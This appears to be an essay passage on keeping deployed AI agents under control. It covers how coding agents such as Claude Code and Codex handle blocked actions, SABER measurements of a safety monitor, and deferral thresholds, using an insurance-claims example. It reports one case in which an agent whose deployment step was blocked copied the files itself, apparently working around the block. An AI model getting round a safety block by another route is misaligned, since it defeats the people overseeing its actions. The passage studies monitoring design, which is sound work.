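When a clerk takes one step and hands the claim back, the agent has to continue from a situation it didn't create. A developer could include such interruptions in joint training. With a frozen agent, the insurer can only describe the interruption in the text the model reads next. Claude Code and Codex do this when they block an action, telling the agent about the refusal and instructing it to look for a safer way. Claude Code turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

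No published test isolates how much worse agents do after a human steps in, but the SABER results give an indication. When Wu and colleagues added Caper to the same agent, harm fell from 19.7% to 6.7%, but safe completions also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%. The share of tasks that ended without harm, completion or a clear refusal rose from 13.7% to 25.5%. Some of these tasks may have had no safe solution, and some blocks may have been mistakes, but part of the increase probably comes from agents that didn't recover. Agents often recovered when a safe way existed. On the tasks with a harmful tool, safe completions rose from 17.6% to 60.8%. In one case, the agent was supposed to run a deployment tool that also overwrote source code, and after the block it copied the files itself.

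Piatrashyn and colleagues noticed that once the larger model had taken a step, the small model's uncertainty at later steps changed, so a threshold set on its solo runs no longer gave exactly the planned number of calls to the larger model. The difference was small, but the expert in that study was another language model acting through the same interface. A clerk who phones the garage and changes the record by hand leaves the agent with much less information. The insurer should write each intervention into the agent's history and calibrate on runs that include interventions.

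The deferral rule should also account for poor recovery after a deferral. Suppose that handing a claim back to the agent adds 0.10 to the expected loss because the agent sometimes loses track. For the instruction to the garage, the expected loss from a consultation then rises from 0.05 to 0.15, which is more than the gain of 0.12. If the clerk finishes the claim instead, adding only 0.04, the total is 0.09 and deferring is worthwhile again.
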